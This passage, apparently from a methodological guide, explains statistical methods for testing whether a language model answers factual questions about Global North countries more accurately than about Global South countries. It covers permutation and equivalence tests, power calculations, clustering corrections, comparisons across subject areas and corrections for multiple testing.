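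A permutation test also needs enough countries. With three countries in each region, there are only 20 ways to divide them, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. WorldBench's comparison with random groups of countries was an early, less formal version of this test.

For small matched tests, a permutation test on whole countries is probably the best default. It makes few assumptions, automatically accounts for clustering and works with any measure of the gap. The researcher can report the interval from the country averages alongside the test result.

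| Test | Unit | p-value in the example | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-proportion z-test | Answer | 0.09 | Several hundred independent answers |
| Fisher's exact test | Answer | 0.18 | A small sample, with one right-or-wrong answer per country |
| t-test | Country | 0.23 | Similar numbers of questions per country, and an interval in points |
| Mann–Whitney test | Country | 0.24 | Error measures with extreme values |
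| Permutation test | Country | 0.30 | Few countries, with several answers each |

The researcher should choose the test before looking at the results. Running all five and reporting the lowest p-value would make false positives more likely.

### Mixed-effects logistic regression

When a test covers several dozen countries and many questions, a mixed-effects logistic regression can use every answer and still allow for clustering. For one model, with one answer to each question about each country, the formula is

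log[pij / (1 − pij)] = β0 + β1 × Northi + ui + vj

Here pij is the probability of a right answer to question j about country i, and Northi is 1 for northern countries and 0 for southern ones. The term ui raises or lowers the odds of a right answer for country i, and vj does the same for question j. The regression assumes that the ui and the vj each follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and that answers are independent given the country and question.

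The main result is β1. The odds ratio is e^β1, which is above 1 if the language model does better on Global North questions. In the R package lme4, the regression formula is `correct ~ north + (1 | country) + (1 | question)`.

This approach handles unequal numbers of questions better than country averages do, because a country with 30 answers counts for more than one with three. The question term also helps when matching is incomplete, because it adjusts for some countries getting harder questions. If the data include several wordings of each question, the researcher should add a term for each combination of country and question. Otherwise, the regression treats the repeated answers as more independent than they are.

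Hung's regression has a term for each country, which accounts for much of the clustering when comparing regions, but it has no terms for individual questions or statistics.

The odds ratio from such a regression is usually further from 1 than the one calculated from the overall percentages, because it compares equally hard questions about countries with similar baselines. The gap in percentage points is the difference between two average predicted probabilities, one calculated with every country labelled northern and the other with every country labelled southern.

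The regression can also fail without an obvious warning. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reports that the regression can estimate the variation between clusters as zero even in data simulated with clustering. It then gives the same result as an ordinary regression that ignores clusters. In the paper, clustered standard errors calculated directly were 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as the naive ones. The researcher should therefore check the estimated variation between countries and not take a zero as proof that clustering is absent.

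The ten-country example is too small for this method. Five countries per region give a poor estimate of how much countries vary, and four questions give an even worse estimate of how much questions vary. If a larger test has only a few statistics, it is safer to give each one an ordinary term than to assume that their difficulties follow a normal curve.

### When the result isn't significant

None of the tests finds a significant gap in the example, but this doesn't show that the model is equally accurate on both regions. The interval from country averages runs from −19 to +69 points, so the data are compatible with a moderate southern lead, no gap or a very large northern lead. A test this small would miss most real gaps. The p-value of 0.30 also doesn't mean that there is a 30% chance of no gap.

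Readers can make the same mistake with published results. In Hung's regression, Oceania didn't differ significantly from Europe, with an odds ratio for fabrication of 0.94 and a p-value of 0.85. The paper doesn't give a confidence interval for this ratio, but the p-value implies one of roughly 0.5 to 1.8. The odds of fabrication for Oceania could therefore be anywhere from half to nearly twice those for Europe.

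To support a claim of no gap, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rule out any gap large enough to matter:

1. Before seeing the results, choose the largest gap that would be too small to matter, such as 10 points. This is the margin.
2. Calculate a 90% interval for the gap, using a method that allows for clustering.
3. Claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10 points.

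The procedure uses a 90% interval instead of the usual 95% because it amounts to two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One test is for ruling out a northern lead of 10 points or more, and the other is for ruling out a southern lead of that size.

In the ten-country example, the 90% interval is −10 to +60 points, which is far too wide to show equivalence. Even identical scores wouldn't show it in a test this small. If the model had been right on 14 of 20 questions about each region, with each question about a different country, the gap would be zero and the p-value from Fisher's test would be 1, but the 90% interval would still run from −23 to +23 points.

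If accuracy is near 70% and the measured gap is exactly zero, the interval fits inside the 10-point margin only with at least about 114 independent questions per region. With four questions per country and the same clustering as in the example, that requires about 47 countries per region, which could be most of the North. A wider margin would require fewer countries, but the margin should depend on how the model's answers will be used. A 20-point margin would be hard to defend if a ministry planned to base health budgets on those answers.

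A gap can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. A very large test might find a gap of 2 points with a 90% interval of +1 to +3. The gap is then probably real, but an equivalence test with a 10-point margin would also succeed.

### Reporting the result

A useful report includes the number of right answers for each region, the number of countries, wordings and models in the data, the gap with its interval, and the test used. Publishing every answer with its country, statistic and score lets readers repeat the analysis with another test.

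None of these tests can correct mistakes in the scoring. Arawjo found that when another language model grades the answers, tests on its uncorrected grades can produce too many false positives, even if the grader agrees closely with people. For right-or-wrong grades, closer agreement reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Arawjo's software corrects the test using human grades for a random sample of at least 15 answers.

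For the ten-country example, a researcher could write:

On questions about the same four health statistics for each country, the model correctly answered 16 of 20 about five northern countries and 11 of 20 about five southern countries. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher for the northern countries (95% interval −19 to +69, from country averages; p = 0.30, permutation test on whole countries). These data neither establish a gap nor rule out a large one.

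## Small samples

A test set with thousands of questions may have only a few dozen about countries in the Global South in any one subject area. One example is SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) sorted all 4,326 SimpleQA questions by region.

| Group | Questions | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|
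| Global South | 362 | 8.4% |
| Global South without Colombia | 234 | 5.4% |
| Global North | 2,891 | 66.8% |
| No geographic reference | 1,201 | 27.8% |

(The last three rows already add up to 4,326, so the audit apparently counted the 128 Colombian questions in one of the last two groups as well.)

The questions about Colombia include 117 that ask for the founding date of a municipality, all of which Zahra and colleagues traced to a single contributor. They make up almost a third of the southern questions, and Li found that founding years of towns are unusually hard for models. If a model gets 10% of these dates right and 40% of all other questions in both regions, it will score 40% on the North and about 30% on the South. The 10-point gap would come entirely from this contributor's questions.

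The cluster's 117 questions also provide much less information than 117 independent questions would. If the answers have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is about 24, so the cluster provides about as much information as five independent questions.

Global MMLU, a multilingual exam test, has a similar imbalance. Zahra and colleagues cite earlier work finding that 84.9% of its questions requiring geographic knowledge were about North America or Europe.

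### How many questions a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it will give a significant result if there really is a gap of a certain size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a significance threshold of 0.05. The number of independent questions this requires in each region is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [pN(1 − pN) + pS(1 − pS)] / (pN − pS)²

where pN and pS are the true accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. To tell 80% accuracy from 70%, a researcher needs 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 questions per region. Telling 80% from 60% takes only 79, but telling 80% from 75% takes about 1,090. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions.

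SimpleQA has plenty of northern questions but only 234 southern ones, which limits its statistical power. The table shows the probability of detecting a gap between 80% and 70% accuracy. The audit doesn't report how the southern questions are divided between topics, so the topic rows assume they have the same mix of topics as the whole test.

| Topic | All questions | Southern questions, without Colombia | Power |
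|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 4,326 | 234 | 90% |
| Science and technology | 833 | about 45 | 30% |
| Politics | 676 | about 37 | 25% |
| Geography | 406 | about 22 | 17% |
| History | 157 | about 8 | 9% |

The whole test could probably detect a 10-point gap, but no single topic could do so reliably. Adding northern questions would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would reduce the standard error of the overall gap only from 3.1 points to 3.0. These figures assume independent answers, so the real power is lower.

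### Gaps that point the wrong way

When a test is very small, even the direction of the observed gap is unreliable. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% on the North and 65% on the South, and a researcher asks 15 questions about each. The standard error of the gap is

√[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 15] = 17.1 points

The true gap of 5 points is 0.29 standard errors above zero. The observed gap will be negative about 38% of the time, by the normal approximation.

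An exact calculation gives a southern lead 31% of the time, a tie 15% and a northern lead 54%. (The normal curve has no ties, so it splits them between the two sides.) If the same 5-point gap existed in eight subject areas, each with 15 questions per region, the chance of a northern lead in all eight would be less than 1%. A researcher could easily mistake the mixed results for real differences between subjects.

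With 100 questions per region, the measured gap would still favor the wrong region about 22% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 470 questions per region.

### Why significant gaps are exaggerated

Reporting only significant gaps does not avoid this problem. With 15 questions per region, a gap must be at least 33 points to be significant, even by the lenient normal approximation. (By Fisher's exact test, even a 40-point gap, with 13 right answers against 7, narrowly misses significance at p = 0.0502.) If the true gap is 5 points, every significant result will be at least six times the true size.

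Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend calculating two kinds of error among significant results. A Type S error is a significant result with the wrong sign. The Type M error, or exaggeration ratio, is the average size of significant results divided by the true effect. The table gives both for true accuracies of 70% and 65%, using the normal approximation.

| Questions per region | Power | Significant gaps with the wrong sign | Average size of significant gaps | Exaggeration ratio |
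|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6% | 20% | 40 points | 8 |
| 100 | 12% | 3% | 16 points | 3.2 |
| 300 | 26% | 0.2% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 1,374 | 80% | Almost none | 5.6 points | 1.1 |

The wrong-sign figures here are lower than the 38% above because they cover only significant gaps.

A large sample can still have this problem if the true effect is small. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 people which found that 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents, a significant difference (p = 0.015). But known influences on the sex ratio rarely shift it by more than about one percentage point, and the study's standard error was 3.3 points. If the true difference were one point, significant results would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be eight times too large on average. These figures are almost the same as for the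 15-question test, because the true effect is again about 0.3 standard errors.

van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that exaggeration always increases as power falls. They also prove that when power is 50% or less, the 95% intervals of significant results contain the true value less than 95% of the time. In the 15-question example, the figure is only about 38%.

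Their remedy is shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards zero and is closely related to partial pooling.

To calculate either kind of error, a researcher has to assume a true gap. Gelman and Carlin advise basing it on outside evidence, since the study's own estimate may be exaggerated. Published geographic gaps range from about 30 points in favour of the North to about 11 in favour of the South, so it makes sense to try several values. With 15 questions per region, power would be about 15% for a gap between 80% and 65% accuracy, and 44% for one between 80% and 50%.

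*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these measures are of little help in designing studies or interpreting results. It favors alternatives such as the critical effect size, the smallest effect that could have been significant. This is easier to report because it requires no guess about the true gap. With 15 questions per region, the critical effect size is 33 points, and reporting it warns readers that the test could have found only a very large gap.

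### Adding countries instead of questions

The figure of 290 questions per region assumes that answers are independent. If a test has several questions about each country, the number of countries matters too, and adding questions about the same countries can't make up for having too few of them.

Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, give a simple check for medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment. It works equally well for countries. Let n be the number of independent questions needed per region, k the number of countries per region and ρ the correlation between answers about the same country. The test is feasible only if k is greater than nρ. The number of questions needed per country is then

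m = n(1 − ρ) / (k − nρ)

With n = 290 and ρ = 0.2, the test needs more than 58 countries per region. The table's last column shows the smallest gap a test could detect with 80% power if it had unlimited questions about each country.

| Countries per region | Questions per country for a 10-point gap | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No number is enough | 34 points |
| 10 | No number is enough | 24 points |
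| 20 | No number is enough | 17 points |
| 50 | No number is enough | 11 points |
| 60 | About 120 | 10 points |
| 70 | 20 | 9 points |
| 100 | 6 | 8 points |

At this correlation, doubling the questions per country from five to ten reduces the standard error by about 12%, while doubling the number of countries reduces it by 29%.

Qiu's maths test, whose problems are variants of shared templates, shows the same pattern. Drawing the 100 problems from 50 templates instead of 100 raised the standard deviation of the score from 2.7 points to 3.9, and using only 20 templates raised it to 6.6. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so going from five problems per template to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. Questions about the same country are probably less alike than problems from the same template, but it is still best to spread a fixed number of questions over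 as many countries as possible.

The North may have fewer than 60 countries, depending on the definition. But a test that covers most of a region has less uncertainty than the table shows. If it includes k of the region's K countries, chosen at random, the variance from the choice of countries is multiplied by 1 − k/K. For a test with 40 of 50 northern countries, this leaves a fifth of that variance. Qiu's predictions were off by 13–35% without this kind of correction.

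The correction is appropriate for describing a model's accuracy on the countries that exist. It doesn't help show that being in the Global South affects accuracy, because for that question the existing countries are only a limited set of examples.

### Which of Hung's themes allow a test

Hung's June study has 35,880 responses, but some of its eight themes have too few countries for any North–South comparison. For each theme, the table uses the statistic with the widest coverage. The detectable gap is calculated assuming accuracy of about 30%, one answer per country and an equal number of countries in each region, which is the most favourable split.

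| Theme | Countries | Smallest detectable gap | Is a North–South test possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 198 | 18 points | Yes |
| Transparency | 171 | 20 points | Yes |
| Regulation | 124 | 23 points | Only with a check for guessing |
| Accountability | 80 | 29 points | Only for a very large gap |
| Ethics | 35 | 43 points | Hardly |
| Security | 36 | – | No |
| Safety | 25 | – | No |
| Fairness | 21 | – | No |

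Hung rules out broad comparisons between countries for Security, because its 36 countries are mostly European. The fairness data cover the 16 to 21 countries that report graduates by sex to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries, so presumably very few of those covered are in the Global South.

Safety has values for only 22 to 25 countries, so its Global South average would depend heavily on China. Qwen got only one of its 342 Safety responses right, so that single answer would decide which region scored higher. The 342 responses test only 114 reference values, each in three wordings.

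Regulation has enough countries, but so many of its values are zero that a test also needs the country-blind baseline.

Even for Transparency and Adoption, the two best themes, one answer per country isn't enough to detect a gap of 11 points, the average across Hung's four models. If answers about the same country have a correlation of 0.2, Transparency would need about seven answers per country and Adoption about five. Transparency has up to 14, from three statistics over several years, so it could probably support a test. Adoption has up to ten for some European countries but often three or fewer for countries in the Global South, so it may not have enough.

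### Why the usual error bars are too narrow

The usual 95% interval for accuracy is the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a normal curve. This approximation is poor when there are few questions. The formula also calculates the standard error from the observed accuracy, so a lucky score can make the result look more certain than it is.

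Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% and the test has 15 questions. If the model gets 14 right, the usual 95% interval runs from 81% to 106%, which excludes the true value and includes impossible ones. If the model gets all 15 right, the interval has zero width. Over repeated tests, this interval would contain the true accuracy only 81% of the time, compared with 98% for the Wilson interval.

Bowyer and colleagues tested such intervals more systematically. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, then simulated 200 tests for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They ran this experiment, with its 80,000 simulated tests, five times. The usual intervals contained the true accuracy less often than they should at every size.

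| Interval | Performance in small samples |
|---|---|
| Normal curve | Too narrow |
| Resampling the questions (bootstrap) | Too narrow |
| Wilson | About right |
| Bayesian, with all accuracies equally likely beforehand | About right |
| Clopper–Pearson, an exact method | Reliable but wider than necessary |

They recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single accuracy, and the Bayesian method for a difference or an odds ratio. They set no exact sample size above which the usual intervals are safe, because the recommended methods are easy to use and do no worse in large samples.

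Arawjo ran separate simulations for tests with fewer than 100 items, using both invented data and real benchmark results, and also recommends the Wilson interval. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. That minimum is sensible, but 15 questions per region are still far too few to detect most gaps. Arawjo hasn't yet validated the software's intervals for differences between independent groups, which are needed to compare northern and southern countries.

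### Zero cells and regressions that fail

In a small test, a model may get every question about one region wrong. Suppose it correctly answers 5 of 12 questions about the North and none of 12 about the South, with each question about a different country. The odds ratio is (5/7) / (0/12), which is infinite.

A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts. The odds ratio becomes (5.5/7.5) / (0.5/12.5), or about 18, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 380. That interval is too wide to be much use, so the gap in percentage points is more informative. It is 42 points, with a Newcombe interval of +9 to +68. Fisher's test also works with a zero count and gives p = 0.037.

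Logistic regression fails in the same situation. If every southern answer is wrong, a larger odds ratio always fits the data slightly better, so there is no best estimate. The software stops at an arbitrary point and may report an odds ratio in the millions with an enormous standard error. The standard p-value can then be close to 1, even though the regions' results differ greatly.

Firth's method solves this by penalising extreme estimates. For a simple comparison of two regions, it gives the same result as adding 0.5 to each count. For a mixed-effects regression, a researcher can use a Bayesian version with a prior that makes extreme odds ratios unlikely. For example, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2.5 on the log odds ratio puts 95% of the probability on odds ratios between about 1/134 and 134. With so little data, the choice of prior can affect the result, so a second prior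 is worth trying.

If a model gets every question wrong in both regions, no method can compare its accuracy between them. The researcher can still report an upper limit on accuracy. Llama got none of its 342 Safety responses right, which gives a Wilson upper limit of 1.1% if the responses are independent. Counting each of the 114 reference values once raises the limit to 3.3%, and counting each of 25 countries once raises it to 13%.

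### Too few countries for cluster methods

Clustered standard errors are too small when a test has few countries. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) describes two situations in which they are especially unreliable. In the first, a few clusters are much larger than the rest, as in Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's test, where Brazil supplies 120 of the 180 South American questions. In the second, one of the groups contains only a few clusters, as the South would in Hung's security data.

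The paper recommends the cluster jackknife, which measures how much the result depends on each country:

1. Leave out one country and recalculate the gap.
2. Do this for every country in turn.
3. Square the differences between these gaps and the original one, and add them up.
4. Multiply by (G − 1)/G, where G is the total number of countries, and take the square root. This is the standard error.

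In the ten-country health example, where the gap is 25 points, the jackknife gives a standard error of 20.2 points, compared with 17.0 from the ordinary clustered formula. The jackknife 95% interval is −21 to +71 points, close to the one from country averages.

Another remedy is to estimate the correlation within countries from earlier models' answers and widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. When Qiu tried this on the maths test, with 100 problems from ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 54% of the time, and the widened ones 93%. Qiu recommends estimating the correlation from at least 15 sources, because smaller pilots gave much less reliable predictions.

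Neither remedy is enough when a test includes only two or three southern countries. A researcher could still compare Mexico and Colombia with the northern countries, but should describe the result as a finding about those two countries.

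## Comparing gaps across subject areas

Suppose a researcher tests a model in four subject areas, asking 20 questions about each region in each area. The results below are invented, and the health row repeats the earlier example of 16 and 11 right answers.

| Subject | North right | South right | Gap in points | Odds ratio | p-value (Fisher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 16 of 20 | 11 of 20 | +25 | 3.3 | 0.18 |
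| Law | 12 of 20 | 7 of 20 | +25 | 2.8 | 0.20 |
| Education | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 | +15 | 2.4 | 0.45 |
| Regulation | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 | +5 | 1.2 | 1.00 |

A reader might want to know three different things about these results, and each needs its own test.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Is there a gap after allowing for subject? | Mantel–Haenszel test |
| Does the gap differ between subjects? | Breslow–Day test, or an interaction term in a regression |
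| Which subjects have a gap? | A separate test for each subject, with a correction for multiple testing |

Here there is fairly good evidence of an overall gap and no evidence that it differs between subjects, yet no single subject has a significant gap. These findings can seem to contradict each other. The calculations below treat all 160 answers as independent until the discussion of shared countries.

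### A gap after allowing for subject

Adding up the right answers for each region and testing the totals (54 of 80 and 40 of 80) works here because both regions have the same number of questions in every subject. If the mix of subjects differed between regions, the totals could show a gap that exists in no subject, or reverse the gap found within subjects (Simpson's paradox).

The Mantel–Haenszel test avoids this by comparing the regions within each subject and then combining the comparisons. For each subject, it uses the number of right northern answers one would expect if region made no difference:

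expected = nN × r / t

variance = nN × nS × r × w / [t² × (t − 1)]

Here nN and nS are the numbers of northern and southern questions, r and w are the total numbers of right and wrong answers, and t is the total number of questions. Fisher's exact test uses the same quantities.

| Subject | Right on North | Expected | Difference | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 16 | 13.5 | +2.5 | 2.25 |
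| Law | 12 | 9.5 | +2.5 | 2.56 |
| Education | 17 | 15.5 | +1.5 | 1.79 |
| Regulation | 9 | 8.5 | +0.5 | 2.51 |
| Total | 54 | 47 | +7.0 | 9.10 |

The test statistic is the total difference divided by the square root of the total variance, so z = 7.0/3.02 = 2.32 and p = 0.02. The combined result is significant because the four differences are in the same direction, although each is weak on its own.

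Huang's *STAT 226 Lecture 8* gives an example from medicine. Studies in Japan, Britain and the United States compared lung cancer in non-smoking women whose husbands did or didn't smoke. The odds ratios were 1.52, 1.60 and 1.32, and none was significant alone. The Mantel–Haenszel test on all three studies together gave p = 0.02.

The same method estimates a common odds ratio:

common odds ratio = Σ(North right × South wrong / t) / Σ(North wrong × South right / t)

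where Σ means adding up over subjects. For the four subjects this is 2.2, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 4.3. The average of the four gaps is 17.5 percentage points, with an interval of about +3 to +32.

The test needs many questions in total, but each subject can have just a few. According to Huang, a table can have as few as two observations. A researcher could therefore use a separate table for each statistic and year, which would also remove differences in difficulty within a subject. A table in which the model got every question right or every question wrong doesn't affect the result.

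The main weakness of the Mantel–Haenszel test is that gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Yu's *Three-Way Contingency Table* describes the test as powerful only if the associations run mostly in one direction. Suppose a model scores 70% on North questions and 40% on South questions in one subject, and the reverse in another, with 50 questions per region in each subject. The Mantel–Haenszel statistic is exactly zero, although each subject has a 30-point gap. The difference between the two gaps is 60 points, or about 4.5 standard errors.

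### Whether the gap differs between subjects

The Breslow–Day test compares the odds ratios in different subjects:

1. Estimate the common odds ratio, which is 2.2 in the example.
2. For each subject, keep the totals fixed and find the number of right northern answers that would give exactly this odds ratio.
3. Square the difference between the observed and fitted numbers, and divide by its variance. The variance is 1/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), where a to d are the fitted numbers of right and wrong answers for the two regions.
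4. Add up the results and compare the total with a chi-squared distribution. The degrees of freedom are the number of subjects minus one.

The observed and fitted numbers are 16 and 15.2 for health, 12 and 11.5 for law, 17 and 16.9 for education, and 9 and 10.4 for regulation. The test statistic, summed over the four subject areas, is 1.29 with three degrees of freedom, which gives p = 0.73.

Unlike the Mantel–Haenszel test, the Breslow-Day test needs a reasonably large sample in every subject. Hoehle, in *Breslow-Day Test for Homogeneity of the Odds Ratios*, advises that at least 80% of the expected counts should be above 5. The example meets this threshold, with 14 of its 16 expected counts above 5. Hoehle also warns that the test can have little power even when it is valid, and suggests that a logistic regression with an interaction term may be better.

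#### The interaction model

An interaction is a difference between differences. For health and regulation, the regression is

log[pij / (1 − pij)] = β0 + β1 × Northi + β2 × Regj + β3 × Northi × Regj + ui + vj + wis

pij, Northi, ui and vj mean the same as in the earlier regression for one subject, and Regj is 1 for regulation questions and 0 for health questions. The new term wis lets a country's questions be unusually easy or hard in subject s, since a model may be accurate on Chad's health statistics but inaccurate on its laws.

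For an average country and question, the log-odds of a right answer are:

| | Health | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| South | β0 | β0 + β2 |
| North | β0 + β1 | β0 + β1 + β2 + β3 |
| North minus South | β1 | β1 + β3 |

β3 is the difference between the two gaps, and e^β3 is the odds ratio for regulation divided by the one for health. A calculation without the country and question terms gives 1.23/3.27 = 0.375, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 2.5. The odds ratio for regulation could therefore be as low as 6% of the one for health or as high as 2.5 times it.

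With more than two subjects, each one after the first gets its own interaction term. To test all the interactions at once, the researcher fits the regression with and without these terms, doubles the difference in log-likelihood (a measure of fit), and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. In the R package lme4, the full formula is `correct ~ north * subject + (1 | country) + (1 | country:subject) + (1 | question)`. Hung's regression has no interaction terms.

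The regression and the Breslow–Day test both compare gaps as odds ratios, so calculating the difference in percentage points is also useful. In the example, the health gap is 20 points larger than the regulation gap, with an interval of −21 to +61.

Detecting a difference between two subjects' gaps (an interaction) takes far more questions than detecting a gap in one subject. Suppose the true accuracies for the two regions are 80% and 60% in one subject and 80% and 70% in another, so the gaps differ by 10 points. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 600 independent questions per region in each subject, or about 2,400 in total. Detecting the 10-point gap in the second subject alone takes 580 in total.

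#### When the same countries appear in every subject

A researcher will usually ask about the same countries in each subject. The gaps are then related, because a model that knows a lot about Norway will tend to do well on questions about both its health and its laws. This makes the gaps easier to compare. Suppose the researcher adds four law questions to the earlier health test of ten countries.

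| Country | Health, right of 4 | Law, right of 4 | Health minus law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Germany | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Japan | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Canada | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Portugal | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| India | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Brazil | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Kenya | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Chad | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Laos | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gap is +25 points in health and +15 in law, with standard errors of 19 and 16 points when calculated from country averages. If the two gaps were independent, the 10-point difference between them would have a standard error of 25 points.

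But the last column already contains the comparison for each country. It averages 1.0 for the North and 0.6 for the South, a difference of 0.4 questions out of four, or 10 points. The standard error of this difference is only 10 points, because subtracting one subject from the other removes each country's overall level of accuracy. A t-test on the last column gives p = 0.35. With more countries, the researcher could shuffle the region labels between whole countries instead.

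A permutation test on the average of the within-subject gaps can similarly replace the Mantel–Haenszel test when the subjects share countries.

Clustering has the opposite effect if each country supplies questions in only one subject, making the interaction look more certain than it is. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, found this in an analysis of five commercial speech recognition systems. The data were 4,282 audio snippets from 105 speakers, each of whom belonged to one combination of race and gender. When they treated the snippets as independent, they found an interaction between race and gender (p < 0.001). When they averaged the error rates for each speaker first, the effects of race and gender remained but the evidence for an interaction disappeared. They concluded that there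 might still be an interaction, but that they couldn't establish it from these data.

### Significant in one subject but not in another

Separate tests that find a significant gap in one subject but not in another don't show that the two gaps differ, though people often conclude that they do. For example, a model might have a gap of 20 points in law and 10 points in health, each with a standard error of 8.

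| | Estimate | Standard error | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in law | 20 | 8 | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| Gap in health | 10 | 8 | 1.25 | 0.21 |
| Law minus health | 10 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 0.38 |

The last row shows that the data don't support the conclusion that the model is biased on law but not on health. If the gaps are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(8² + 8²) = 11.3 points, so a difference of 10 points could easily be due to chance. The gap in health could also be as large as 26 points.

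Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The difference "between significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, stress that even p-values that look very different can come from similar estimates, so this problem goes beyond results just either side of 0.05. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p = 0.2, which most people would dismiss, with p = 0.005, which most would call strong evidence. The z values are 1.28 and 2.81. If the two experiments are equally precise, the difference between their results is only about 1.1 times its standard error.

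The mistake is widespread in other fields. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined studies of whether males and females respond differently to a treatment, and found that researchers tested for an interaction only 29% of the time. Most of the rest compared significance in one sex with non-significance in the other. The paper also cites a survey of 520 neuroscience articles, which found the mistake in about half of those where it could most easily occur.

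It is also a mistake to assume that two significant gaps are the same size. Gaps of 50 and 20 points, each with a standard error of 8, are both significant, and so is the 30-point difference between them (z = 2.7). Reporting only that the model has a gap in both subjects would omit that difference.

### Finding the subjects that have a gap

A researcher who wants to name particular subjects has to test each one, and every extra test is another chance of a false alarm. If a model has no gap in any of eight subjects, and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level is

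1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%

Testing four models separately on eight subjects makes 32 tests. If the tests were independent and there were no real gaps, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level would be 81%. Models make similar mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds at least as many gaps:

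1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only those before it are significant.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method also sorts the p-values, but compares the smallest with 1 × 0.05/8, the next with 2 × 0.05/8, and so on. The researcher finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, and counts it and every smaller one as significant. The table shows both methods applied to eight invented p-values.

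| Subject | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.001 | 0.0063 | Yes | 0.0063 | Yes |
| Health | 0.007 | 0.0071 | Yes | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Education | 0.014 | 0.0083 | No | 0.0188 | Yes |
| Energy | 0.022 | 0.0100 | No | 0.0250 | Yes |
| Trade | 0.041 | 0.0125 | No | 0.0313 | No |
| Agriculture | 0.18 | 0.0167 | No | 0.0375 | No |
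| Transport | 0.39 | 0.0250 | No | 0.0438 | No |
| Culture | 0.74 | 0.0500 | No | 0.0500 | No |

The gap is significant in five of the eight subjects without a correction for multiple comparisons, in four with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and in two with the Holm correction. With the Bonferroni correction, it would be significant only in law, because the second-smallest p-value, 0.007, is just above the threshold of 0.05/8 (0.00625).

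The methods give different results because they limit different error rates. Holm keeps the probability of even one false alarm below 5%, so it suits claims about particular subjects, such as advice to a ministry not to use a model for questions about foreign law. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. It suits screening, where a researcher tests 200 statistics and will check the significant ones with new questions. If no gaps existed, about ten of the 200 would be significant by chance without correction. For a published list of eight subjects, Holm is usually the better choice.

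Holm's method is valid even when the tests are related, but it is then stricter than necessary. If the same countries appear in all eight subjects, a permutation test can account for the relationship between the tests. The researcher shuffles the region labels between countries, recalculates all eight gaps, divides each by its standard error and records the largest absolute value. After thousands of shuffles, the corrected p-value for law is the share of shuffles in which this largest value is at least as large as the absolute value observed for law.

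Arawjo also found, in simulations of AI systems tested on the same items, that familiar corrections for multiple comparisons are too conservative when the comparisons are related. Arawjo recommends either Shaffer's procedure, which uses the logical links between pairwise comparisons, or Romano and Wolf's, which uses resampling and needs at least 30 items. Shaffer's procedure could help when comparing the gaps in eight subjects, because there are 28 pairwise comparisons. It doesn't help when testing each of the eight subjects separately for a gap, because whether there is a gap in law has no logical bearing on whether there is one in health.

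### Partial pooling

Corrections for multiple testing change which gaps count as significant, but not the estimates themselves. A subject with few questions can still have a wildly inaccurate gap. Partial pooling pulls each estimate towards the average of all subjects:

pooled gap = average gap + [τ² / (τ² + SE²)] × (observed gap − average gap)

Here SE is the standard error of the subject's observed gap, and τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps between subjects. The pooled estimate stays close to the average gap if SE is much larger than τ, and close to the observed gap if SE is much smaller.

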